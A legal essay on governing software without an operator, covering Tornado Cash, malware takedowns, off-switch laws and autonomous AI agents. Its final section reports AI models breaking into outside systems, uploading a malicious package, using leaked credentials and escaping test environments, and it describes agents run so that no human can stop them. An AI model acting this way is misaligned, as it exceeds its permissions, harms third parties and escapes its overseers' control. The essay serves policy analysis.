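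The exception would not help prosecutors against Anna, because a duty to act makes no sense when action is impossible. Miller could have called the fire brigade, but Anna cannot do anything about the pool. The objection is much weaker for Storm. Prosecutors did tell the jury that he had failed to install better safeguards, which sounds like blaming him for an omission, but they also relied on things he did, such as paying for the website and promoting the service.

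### What the Justice Department has promised

While its New York office was prosecuting Storm, the Justice Department in Washington was moving away from such cases. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, wrote in a memo to prosecutors that the department "is not a digital assets regulator". He told them to stop charging regulatory violations in cryptocurrency cases, including unlicensed money transmission, unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Prosecutors trimmed the charges against Storm the following month because of the memo.

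Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, went further on 21 August 2025, two weeks after the verdict. "Merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime," he said, as quoted in The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime'*. Storm had just been convicted under the part of section 1960 that covers criminal money. Under Galeotti's new policy, as summarised in WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025), the department would bring no new charges of that kind over software that is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and gives no third party custody or control over their assets. Alston & Bird (2025) traces the change to developers' reliance on earlier guidance, probably FinCEN's from 2019.

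Anna would be safe under this policy. Storm's position is less clear, partly because Galeotti did not define "truly decentralised" and partly because the policy covers only new charges. A writer for Bitcoin Magazine thought the department would still have prosecuted both Storm and the makers of Samourai Wallet. Later events support him. The Samourai developers went to prison after the speech. Seven months after it, prosecutors asked to retry Storm for money laundering and sanctions violations, offences that Galeotti had said the department would continue to pursue.

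Galeotti's promise, made in a speech, also isn't legally binding. Federal prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges, so a future administration could prosecute somebody who relied on the promise.

### Bills to protect developers

Congress could give developers firmer protection. The House passed a market bill in July 2025, and the Senate's version, the *Clarity Act*, has a title on protecting software developers. That title includes the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which aims to stop the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot control their users' money. It would adopt the control requirement that Failla refused to read into section 1960.

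This would protect Anna, and it would probably have protected Storm on the count he lost. It would help him less on the other two counts, because a person can launder money or break sanctions without being a money transmitter. A rule based only on control is also weak because it ignores what a developer knows. Someone who maintains a mixer's website, profits from its use and watches North Korean money go through could be exempt from money transmission law as long as he never holds a key to the pool.

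The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police organisation, had similar worries. It opposed the bill in April 2026 because of the developer provisions but began supporting it on 24 July, according to Paul Hastings' *Senate Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*. The Block's *Senate releases latest version of Clarity Act including software developer protections* (2026) reports that the text released that week kept the protections. Republicans revised the provisions on decentralised finance again in September.

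By then, the main obstacle was a dispute over ethics rules that had little to do with developers. Many Democrats would not support the bill without stricter rules to deal with President Trump's own cryptocurrency businesses, according to Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026). On 15 September 2026, a motion to take up the bill needed 60 votes and failed by 49 to 50. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill was still pending in late October. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

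## Seizing or deleting software that has no operator

Anna, the imaginary developer who gave up control of her mixer and never helped anyone use it, would probably escape conviction in the United States. But a government can sometimes act without a defendant, by asking a court to confiscate a ship or a sum of money from whoever has it, or to let police delete a program from other people's computers. Neither power requires an operator, but the authorities must be able to reach the property or the program.

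### Lawsuits against ships and money

An in rem action is a court case that names a thing as the defendant instead of its owner, as in *United States v. Approximately $1.67 Million*. The practice comes largely from maritime law, where a ship might be in port while its owner was on another continent. A marshal takes charge of the ship, and the court publishes a notice so that anyone with a claim can come forward. If nobody has a good claim, the government can keep or sell the ship, which is called forfeiture. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other ships without its owners' knowledge. Congress has since given innocent owners a defence in most federal forfeiture cases.

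A court can hear a case against property itself even if nobody defends it, which seems ideal for software with no operator. But the court must traditionally have "actual or constructive control" of the property. It can't fine or jail a ship for disobeying an order, as it could a person, so it enforces its judgment by holding the ship. The judgment also settles ownership against everyone, but this has little effect if the court can't decide who ends up with the property.

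A court has constructive control of something when somebody else holds it and is likely to do what the court asks. In a 1995 Second Circuit case, with an opinion by Judge Altimari, the government sought drug money held in London bank accounts. British cooperation gave the American court enough control.

Courts disagree about whether they must control property abroad before they can rule on it. A federal statute allows the government to bring a forfeiture case in the district where part of the crime took place. In 2014 the government used it to pursue assets belonging to Kim Dotcom, who owned the file-sharing site Megaupload, and his colleagues. The assets were in Hong Kong and New Zealand, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticised the case. The owners argued that a court without control of the assets could not give a binding ruling, but the Fourth Circuit ruled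 against them in *United States v. Batato*.

The Ninth Circuit took the other side in *USA v. Nasri* (2024), a case about the foreign bank account of a Canadian living in Dubai. The judges held that due process requires actual or constructive control of the property. The same court had previously read the statute literally and required neither, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

### Private keys and frozen tokens

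Cryptocurrency can fit into this system. On 31 January 2022 federal agents decrypted a file containing the private keys to about 94,000 bitcoin that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex. They immediately moved the coins to an address that the government controlled. Copying the keys would not have been enough, because anyone else with a copy could have spent the coins first.

Governments have a second way to seize a token if the company that issues it can freeze it at any address. In June 2025 the Justice Department brought a forfeiture case against about $225 million in Tether, a token that tracks the dollar. The company behind Tether had already frozen these tokens in 2023, so the government did not need the suspects' keys.

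Governments can seize some of the money connected with Tornado Cash, and token issuers can freeze some of it. Anyone who has a user's note can withdraw the deposit, so police who found an unspent note could take that money out of the pool. They can also wait for the money to leave. In October 2024 the US government sued for about $1.7 million in Tether that it had traced from a North Korean theft through the mixer. An issuer can freeze its tokens while they are still inside an immutable pool. After the 2022 sanctions listing, Circle froze about 75,000 of its USDC tokens at Tornado Cash addresses. But that freeze affected everyone with a deposit there, including people who had done nothing wrong, and it would not work on Ether, which has no issuer.

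### Why a court cannot take hold of a pool's code

None of this gives a court control of the pool itself. No key to its code exists, and no company can freeze it. A foreign bank can hand over an account if its government agrees, but no bank or government holds the pool. Even if the government won a judgment under *Batato*, it could not carry it out. To win, it would have to show that the code was property, since forfeiture statutes, like IEEPA, apply to property.

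A government might try to seize one copy of the software and claim the rest. A case about the *Titanic*, which lies nearly four kilometres deep in international waters, offers a partial precedent. A salvage company brought a wine decanter from the wreck to a federal court in Virginia, which treated it as a token for the whole ship. In 1999 the Fourth Circuit accepted that this gave the court some authority over the wreck, though less than full control.

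A marshal could likewise seize an American computer that holds a copy of Ethereum's records, including the pool's code. But the Virginia court's authority was useful mainly because the court could order rival salvors to stay away and punish any it could reach. A similar order about a pool would amount to a ban on using it, which the government can impose by statute without claiming to have seized anything.

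### How researchers took over PlugX for $7

Deletion has worked better than forfeiture against software that runs without supervision. The clearest example is PlugX, a program that lets hackers control other people's computers and steal their files. Front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security first developed it in 2008, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. In 2020 a hacking group called Mustang Panda modified it to spread through USB flash drives. An infected drive passes the program to a computer, which passes it to the next drive somebody plugs in, so nobody has to direct the spread.

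Computers infected with PlugX sent requests for instructions to a single internet address. In September 2023 researchers at the French security company Sekoia found that nothing was answering at that address and bought it for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that it then received about a thousand requests per second, with 90,000 to 100,000 different addresses contacting it each day. Over six months they counted 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries. The number of infected computers was certainly smaller, because internet providers often give the same machine a new address.

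The hackers had lost control of these machines, but the danger had not gone away. PlugX did not check who was giving it instructions, so anybody who took over the address could have sent commands to all of them. (The researchers did not know whether three other servers connected with the worm were still in use, so "abandoned" describes this server better than it describes PlugX as a whole.)

The same weakness made a clean-up possible. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the server could send in one short reply, but this would leave any flash drives infected. The researchers also wrote a program that could clean a flash drive if it was plugged in at the time, but it had to move the user's files and delete others. They considered this method very intrusive, and the later clean-up relied mainly on the simpler command.

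Sekoia worried that changing strangers' computers might be illegal, so it left the decision to national authorities. French police took charge under the Paris prosecutor and began deleting PlugX in July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data about infected networks, 22 showed interest in deletion and ten went ahead. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion messages to 5,539 IP addresses, or nearly eleven per address, perhaps because many computers shared one connection or because flash drives kept reinfecting them.

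### The American warrants

The FBI joined in with the first of nine warrants on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days. The request for the last one, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, describes the procedure:

1. An infected computer contacts the server, which French police can now use.
2. The server sends a command that makes PlugX report the computer's internet address.
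3. If the address is in the United States, the server sends the self-delete command.
4. PlugX deletes its files and the settings that start it with Windows, then shuts down and removes itself.

The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, published that month, reports that the operation deleted malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

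The legal basis was Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Judges can normally authorise searches only within their own district, so the FBI would have needed a separate warrant for each district where it searched computers. A 2016 amendment allows one judge to authorise remote searches in an investigation of computer damage if the damaged computers are in at least five districts. The FBI had to show probable cause that somebody had committed this crime, but it did not need to arrest or charge anyone.

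Using a search warrant to delete software stretches the rule, which allows investigators to "seize or copy" electronic information but doesn't mention destroying it. The FBI argued that PlugX was an instrument of crime and that deleting it was a way of seizing it. This is reasonable for a program that no computer owner wanted, since a seizure would also remove it from the computer. But nobody argues the other side when a judge considers a warrant application, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on the FBI's argument.

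Rule 41 also requires reasonable efforts to notify the people whose property investigators search. The FBI knew only their internet addresses, so it asked internet providers to pass the notice to their customers, and the authorities posted public announcements. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, so some owners would wait more than four months. It argued that publicity might lead the hackers to alter PlugX, but this was a weak reason because Sekoia had publicly described both the takeover and the delete command in April 2024.

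### Cutting machines off instead of cleaning them

Kelihos, an earlier botnet (a network of infected computers), still had an active operator. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes the arrest of its Russian operator, Pyotr Levashov, in April 2017. The infected computers passed instructions to one another, so seizing one server would not have stopped them. The investigators redirected the computers to their own servers, which cut off Levashov's access without deleting the malicious program.

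Investigators used the same approach on 31 August 2026 against Sality, a botnet that had been active since 2003 and had infected more than 15,000 machines. Each machine kept a list of others to contact. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the company and its partners replaced the entries on these lists with their own servers. Sality's operator could not fix the weakness, because the program could not update how its copies communicated. Police in several countries also acted against web addresses that supplied it with new malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. But Sality remains on the machines until their owners remove it. It accepted new programs only if they carried the operator's cryptographic signature, which probably explains why the investigators did not send one that deleted it.

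American authorities have also continued to change or clean machines directly. In April 2026 the FBI reset home and office routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence had hijacked the routers to steal passwords. In November the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced that a court-authorised operation had removed Gootloader, which criminals used to spread ransomware, from more than 100 servers.

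### Innocent owners, foreign computers and botched deletions

The owners of these machines are victims, and the FBI does not ask them first. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* stresses that the agency changed thousands of routers without their owners' prior knowledge. A commenter on Schneier's security blog post *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) argued that only an emergency could justify this, and that years-old malware was not an emergency.

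The age of an infection is a poor test, because by late 2023 a stranger with $7 could have taken over the PlugX machines. A better test is whether owners would have fixed the problem themselves. In 2022 the FBI acted against another Russian botnet, which ran on office network devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the authorities and one manufacturer had first urged owners to use a free removal tool, but most of the devices were still infected a few weeks later. It is right to ask owners first when there is time, but the request will not reach most of them.

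The PlugX warrants let the FBI collect internet addresses and delete one program, but not read anybody's files. A warrant to search the same computers for evidence of other crimes would be much harder to defend, and judges should not treat the PlugX warrants as a precedent for it.

An American warrant does not give the FBI authority over computers in other countries, so the PlugX warrants covered only machines in the United States. Sekoia's system let each government choose which networks to clean, because a computer in one country may connect through another. This respected national borders but left most of the problem in place. The 5,539 addresses that received deletion messages were only about 6% of the number that had contacted the server on a typical day in early 2024.

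The technique works across borders. In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled another malicious program, Retadup, and deleted the program from more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America. This helped far more people than waiting for each government to act would have. But few governments would accept foreign police routinely changing their citizens' computers, even for a good purpose.

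Deletion can also go wrong. The FBI tested the PlugX command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. Owners of the routers in the 2026 operation could undo the changes with a factory reset, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. These precautions are sensible, but nobody can test every combination of hardware and software, and a fault in a hospital computer would matter more than one in a home router. Deletion may also give owners false confidence. In 2021 the FBI removed hackers' remote-access tools from Microsoft Exchange email servers (warrant papers in U.S. Department of Justice, 2021) but did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in.

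### What makes removal possible

A government can remove software that has no operator if investigators can identify the machines that hold it, a court has authority over those machines, and a command or patch works on them. The PlugX worm met all three conditions on computers that were online in cooperating countries. Investigators could not identify infected flash drives that were unplugged or infected computers with no internet connection, so the worm can start spreading again from those.

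Putting instructions on a blockchain makes removal harder, but not always impossible. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes a botnet that stored its servers' addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain, which nobody could take offline by ordinary means. In May 2026 the company and its partners disrupted this channel and three others at once, so the infected machines could no longer receive instructions. Another malicious program, Aeternum, gets its instructions from smart contracts on the Polygon blockchain. Those contracts do no harm while no infected machine is reading them, but Qrator Labs' *Exploring Aeternum C2* warns that even if every infected machine were clean, the operator could infect new ones and reuse the same contracts.

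A Tornado Cash pool has no infected computers to clean, because the laundering happens on the blockchain. Many of the computers that hold the pool's code are easy to find, and some are in the United States. But the 2016 amendment to Rule 41 covers damaged computers, and these don't qualify because their owners chose to run Ethereum. Congress could create a new kind of warrant that let police wipe the code from every American computer, but the pool would keep running on computers abroad unless most of Ethereum's validators agreed to stop it.

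## Laws that require an off switch before release

Once an immutable program is on a blockchain, a government has few ways to remove it. A legislature could act earlier and require developers to build in an off switch before they release the software. The EU already has such a rule for automated trading. Since 2018, it has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Regulators can enforce this because they license the firms and know where to find them. A rule for smart contracts would be harder to enforce because anyone can publish one.

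### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

The nearest equivalent for smart contracts is Article 36 of the Data Act, an EU law on access to data that has mostly applied since September 2025. Suppose a car maker agrees to sell driving data to an insurer, and a smart contract releases the data whenever the insurer pays. Article 36 requires that smart contract to allow "safe termination and interruption" and to have "internal functions" that can reset or stop it. The contract must also resist errors and manipulation, control who has access, match the agreement it carries out, and let someone archive its code and records if it has to be shut down.

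The stopping functions must be built into the contract, so a vendor can't comply just by promising to take down a website. An immutable contract would not comply either. But Article 36 does not specify who must control the switch or when they must use it, and it does not give regulators their own way to stop the contract. The car maker could control the switch alone, share control with the insurer or leave the decision to a vote.

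The duty falls on the vendor of an application that uses smart contracts or, if there is no vendor, on anyone whose "trade, business or profession" involves deploying smart contracts for others as part of carrying out data-sharing agreements. DATUREX's *Recital 104*, a copy of the Act's explanation, likewise refers to contracts that "professionals create for others". Anna's mixer is outside the rule because it moves money, not data. A hobbyist who deployed a data-sharing contract for free would probably be outside it too.

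CoinDesk's *EU's Data Act Final Draft Still Contains Controversial Smart Contract Kill Switch* (2023) reported that blockchain companies feared the rules could make most smart contracts unlawful. According to CoinDesk, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that existing smart contracts would survive. The final text supports the Commission, though there are borderline cases. One is a paid "oracle", a service that supplies outside information such as share prices to smart contracts. It arguably carries out an agreement to make data available, and many financial programs depend on one.

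A vendor checks its own contracts and signs a declaration that they comply, which makes the vendor responsible for their compliance. National authorities can impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" financial penalties, including recurring ones. Article 36 does not make a non-compliant contract void, and fining the vendor of an immutable contract would leave the contract running.

### The proposal to delete Article 36

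In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU technology law. It argued that no common standards for complying with the article had been adopted, that terms like "robustness" are unclear, and that a stopping mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains "built on immutable ledgers". The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, keeps the deletion and these reasons.

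This last argument is wrong because a permanent ledger can still hold programs that can be stopped. Nobody can erase an old transaction from Ethereum, but a contract on Ethereum can have a function that makes it reject new ones. Article 36 is incompatible only with immutable contracts, which it is meant to exclude. The complaint about standards is better, since a vendor can't know whether its pause function is good enough. The EU could fix this by writing the standards.

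In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), Italian member Brando Benifei proposed keeping Article 36, arguing that deleting it would remove "important minimum safeguards" that keep automated data sharing controllable. The draft is one committee member's proposal and does not represent the Parliament's position.

The Omnibus has not become law, so Article 36 still applies. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that they could not start negotiating until the Parliament had agreed its own position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest political group was split.

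### Wyoming's rule for DAOs

Wyoming lets a DAO register as a kind of limited liability company, which protects its members from personal liability. In return, the DAO's software must be changeable. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) originally applied this requirement only to DAOs that were "algorithmically managed". A 2022 amendment extended it to any smart contract a DAO uses, according to a summary by the Wyoming Legislature. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*, requires these contracts to be capable of being "updated, modified or otherwise upgraded".

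Read literally, this rule is too broad. Many Ethereum programs rely on an unchangeable contract that converts Ether into a standard token. A Wyoming DAO that used it would break the rule, even if its own software were fully upgradable. A court might read "utilized" as covering only the contracts through which a DAO runs itself, but the legislature should have written that limit into the law.

Wyoming's upgrade requirement is also easy to avoid, because it binds only DAOs that choose to register under that law. Since 2024 the state has offered DAOs another legal form, for nonprofit associations, without the requirement. The DAO behind Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange whose main trading contracts are immutable, adopted that form in 2025. Laws elsewhere also apply only to DAOs that opt in. Utah's definition of a DAO, as quoted in the National Law Review, covers only "an entity formed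 under this chapter".

### The reward for destroying the key

These rules push developers towards keeping control of their software, but other American rules push them towards giving it up:

| Rule | If the developer keeps a key | If she destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, for data-sharing contracts | She can comply | She breaks the rule |
| Wyoming's rule, for registered DAOs | The DAO can comply | The DAO breaks the rule |
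| IEEPA, as *Van Loon* interprets it | OFAC may be able to block the contract | OFAC cannot block the contract |
| The Justice Department's 2025 policy on developers | She may not qualify for protection | She is more likely to qualify |

A developer can obey all of these laws by keeping a key to the off switch and not dealing with sanctioned people. But the laws create conflicting incentives, because a competitor who refuses to add an off switch is safer from sanctions.

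The conflict is limited for now because the rules rarely apply to the same software. OFAC has little reason to sanction a contract between a car maker and an insurer, and Article 36 doesn't cover mixers. The conflict would become serious if a legislature extended the off-switch duty to financial software. Congress could then reduce it by promising that a limited power to stop a contract, used only on a court's order, would not by itself let OFAC block the contract or make its developer a money transmitter. Otherwise, the law would penalise developers for including the off switch it required.

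### California's "full shutdown" duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required an off switch for the largest AI models. It would at first have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The developer would also have had to write down when it would use this power, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure such as the power grid.

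A full shutdown meant stopping the training and any copies of the model, modified or not, that the developer controlled. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it to make this limit clear after open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. A company that published its model for anyone to download could therefore comply by turning off its own copies, even if thousands of others kept running.

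This was the only workable way to write the off-switch duty, but a company could have escaped most of it by giving the model away. To address that danger, a separate provision of the bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe. That provision, not the off-switch duty, would have determined whether a company could publish a dangerous model.

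SB 1047 would also have required the owners of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models on them. This would have made it possible to shut down some copies of a model that the developer no longer controlled, as long as they ran in a large Californian data centre.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly because it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

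### What the enacted AI laws require

California's replacement, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a safety framework, including how they would respond to a critical incident, and must report such incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises in its framework that it can shut its model down is therefore bound by that promise, but it does not have to make one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach.

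The EU's AI Act goes further in two ways. First, people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system controls the button, so an employer can stop its own copy but nobody else's. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate part of the Omnibus postpones them to December 2027 for most systems. The Council of the EU records that member states were to approve that part on 29 June.

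Second, the Act allows authorities to have AI taken off the market. A company that learns its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

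The Act defines a recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or disablement, wording that suits products the maker can't always get back. A car company that recalls a faulty brake, for example, does its duty by writing to owners and offering a repair, even if some ignore the letter. A developer that had published its model could take down the download page and warn users, but could not delete their copies. The Act therefore requires developers to try to recall a model, but not to design it so that a recall would work.

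A US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would ban developers from releasing the most powerful models, including open-source ones, unless they take part in a government testing programme. The tests would check for signs that humans could lose control of a model. The bill does not rely on an off switch. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

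### Three developers under the same rule

Suppose a country required anyone who deploys a mixer to be able to stop new deposits.

The rule would work well against a company that keeps its key. If thieves started using its mixer, a court could order the company to stop deposits and fine it for every day it refused. The main difficulty is that smart contracts can outlive companies, so the law would have to provide for a firm that goes bankrupt or loses its key, perhaps by making it leave a spare key with a trustee.

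Anna would break the rule as soon as she published her mixer and destroyed the key. Prosecutors would not have to show that she meant to help criminals. But punishing her would not restore the key, so the rule could only work by deterring her. The rule would also have to let her publish the source code, for the reasons courts have given in free speech cases. Someone else could then delete the few lines that contain the switch and deploy the rest.

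An anonymous developer abroad would have no reason to comply with a law requiring an off switch. The government could only put pressure on the businesses that connect people to the developer's mixer, by forbidding wallets, exchanges and website hosts to support software without a switch. That would in effect ban the use of such software, and the ban would be much broader than the Tornado Cash sanctions because it would also apply to harmless immutable programs. Sanctioning particular mixers would do less damage.

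### Whether an off switch makes software less safe

Developers object that whoever steals an off switch can use it. In November 2017, many Ethereum wallets made by the company Parity depended on a shared program with a "kill" function. Somebody took control of the program, apparently by accident, and triggered the function. The owners of 587 wallets lost access to about 514,000 ETH, then worth around $150 million, and have never regained it.

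Governments can also order whoever controls a switch to use it. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, which ran a financial service on Ethereum, to help recover cryptocurrency that a hacker had stolen and deposited there. Oasis removed more than $200 million by using its power to update its contracts, and the money went back to the victim. But a government that wanted to seize a dissident's savings could give the same kind of order.

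These cases are good arguments against giving anyone broad powers over a contract, but weaker arguments against a narrow off switch. Parity's function destroyed code that people needed to reach their money, and Oasis could rewrite the rules that protected its users' deposits. A mixer's switch could block new deposits and still allow withdrawals. A thief who gained control of it could close the mixer but not take or freeze anybody's coins. Wyoming's rule is worse than Article 36 in this respect, because someone who can upgrade a contract can often take the money in it.

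Such a switch is also less intrusive than a back door in encryption, to which some governments compare it. A back door exposes people's messages, whereas a government that closed a mixer would learn nothing about who had used it. Honest users would, however, lose their privacy in future. Splitting the key among people in several countries would make the switch harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency.

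Having no off switch is also dangerous. Balancer, another exchange on Ethereum, designed many of its pools so that its team could pause them only for a limited time after launch. When thieves exploited a bug in November 2025 and took more than $100 million, the team paused the pools it could, but many of the affected pools were past that limit.

### People who ignore the rule

The other common objection is that criminals will not install off switches. For mixers, the usual reply is that criminals need other people's transactions to hide among, so if honest users all moved to mixers with an off switch, criminals would have to follow them.

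However, honest users may prefer a mixer nobody can close, particularly if they are hiding from a government. Tornado Cash's pools already exist, and they were heavily used again in 2026. Requiring an off switch in new mixers would do little unless the government also kept people away from the existing ones.

The objection is weaker for the largest AI models. Only a few companies can afford to train one, and governments know who they are. Requiring those companies to build in an off switch would cover most of the danger until others can build comparable models cheaply, provided the companies don't publish their own models first.

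A law requiring an off switch can protect against developers' mistakes even if only honest people obey it. The thieves who attacked The DAO in 2016 and Balancer in 2025 exploited errors by developers who wanted to stop them and would have used a switch if they had had one.

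## How these rules apply to AI agents with no operator

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or money. Most agents today run on a company's servers or under a customer's account, so a government can order someone to stop them. But developers have begun to give agents their own cryptocurrency, and anyone can download some capable AI models and run them without asking their makers. An agent with nobody in charge would raise some of the same legal problems as Tornado Cash. It would be more dangerous in one respect, because it could act without waiting for a user. But it would also be easier to stop. A capable AI model needs too much computing power to run inside a smart contract, so the agent would depend on particular machines.

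### Agents that exist today

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own models describes four incidents in which they broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It had earlier tried and failed to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

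An operator's power to stop an agent does little good if nobody is monitoring the agent. Anthropic was running these models and could have stopped them, but it discovered the incidents only when it searched its records afterwards. In one incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it was unable to abort its task. The break-in came to light in August.

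The models in other incidents that summer also had operators. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it.

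Agents with their own wallets are already common. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that promoted a joke currency in its wallet until the holding was worth over $1 million. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in Ether to an attacker who had given it a malicious command. A third sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. These agents still had human operators. Terminal of Truths, for example, was the project of Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander who could turn it off.

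Some developers have tried to remove that power. In October 2024 engineers from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain company Flashbots ran a Twitter bot whose Ethereum key existed only inside a sealed part of a server's processor, where they could not read it. Marino and Juels report that two projects, ElizaOS and Oasis, now let developers run agents in a similar way across a decentralised network. Whoever owns a server can still unplug it. Nobody appears to have documented an agent that pays all its own hosting bills from a wallet whose key no human holds, but the parts to build one exist.

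### How one letter shut down two models

A government can quickly stop software that has an operator. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The Tornado Cash pools, by contrast, kept running through more than two and a half years of sanctions.

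The government acted because a tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials thought the flaw could help people build cyber weapons, while Anthropic said the flaw had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce used its power to notify a company that a particular export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The user receives answers but never the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, although its letter applied to foreigners from every country.

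Two weeks later Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. The department lifted the controls entirely after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). At least one lawsuit challenged the order, but no court appears to have ruled on it before the controls ended.

A doubtful order was enough because Anthropic's customers, employees and continuing relationship with the government gave it reasons to comply first and argue later. The episode also affected other companies. The administration had presented its framework for testing powerful models as voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argues that after June it was "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government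 has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. This kind of pressure would not work on a program without an operator.

### Four kinds of agent

No court has ruled on an agent without an operator. The answers in this table are inferences from the cases about Tornado Cash, seizures and software companies:

| | Rented server, known customer | Pays its own hosting | Published weights | Money in an immutable contract |
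|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Property** | Server and coins | Server, and probably the coins | Computers holding copies; any copyright | Probably the coins; not the contract, under *Van Loon* |
| **Person to sanction** | The customer, if foreign | Perhaps nobody | The developer, if foreign; individual users | Perhaps nobody |
| **Foreign interest** | If the customer is foreign | If a foreigner keeps a claim or receives the profits | If the developer is foreign | If foreigners stand to receive the money |
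| **Protected speech** | Some of the output | Some of the output | Perhaps the weights too | Some of the output |
| **Gatekeepers** | Host, model provider, exchanges | Hosts, token issuers, exchanges | Download sites, cloud companies | Hosts, token issuers, exchanges |
| **Liable maker** | Usually the customer | Whoever launched it | Developer, if a victim can prove causation | Whoever set it up |
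| **Machine to seize** | Yes | Yes, until the agent moves | Too many | The agent's server, but not the contract |

### An agent on a rented server

Suppose Daniel, an American importer, rents a server from a cloud company and gives an AI agent a wallet to pay his suppliers. The cloud company knows who he is. Police can get a warrant for the server, a court can order Daniel to turn the agent off, and the cloud company can close his account. None of this requires new law, but it is harder to decide who is responsible for what the agent has already done.

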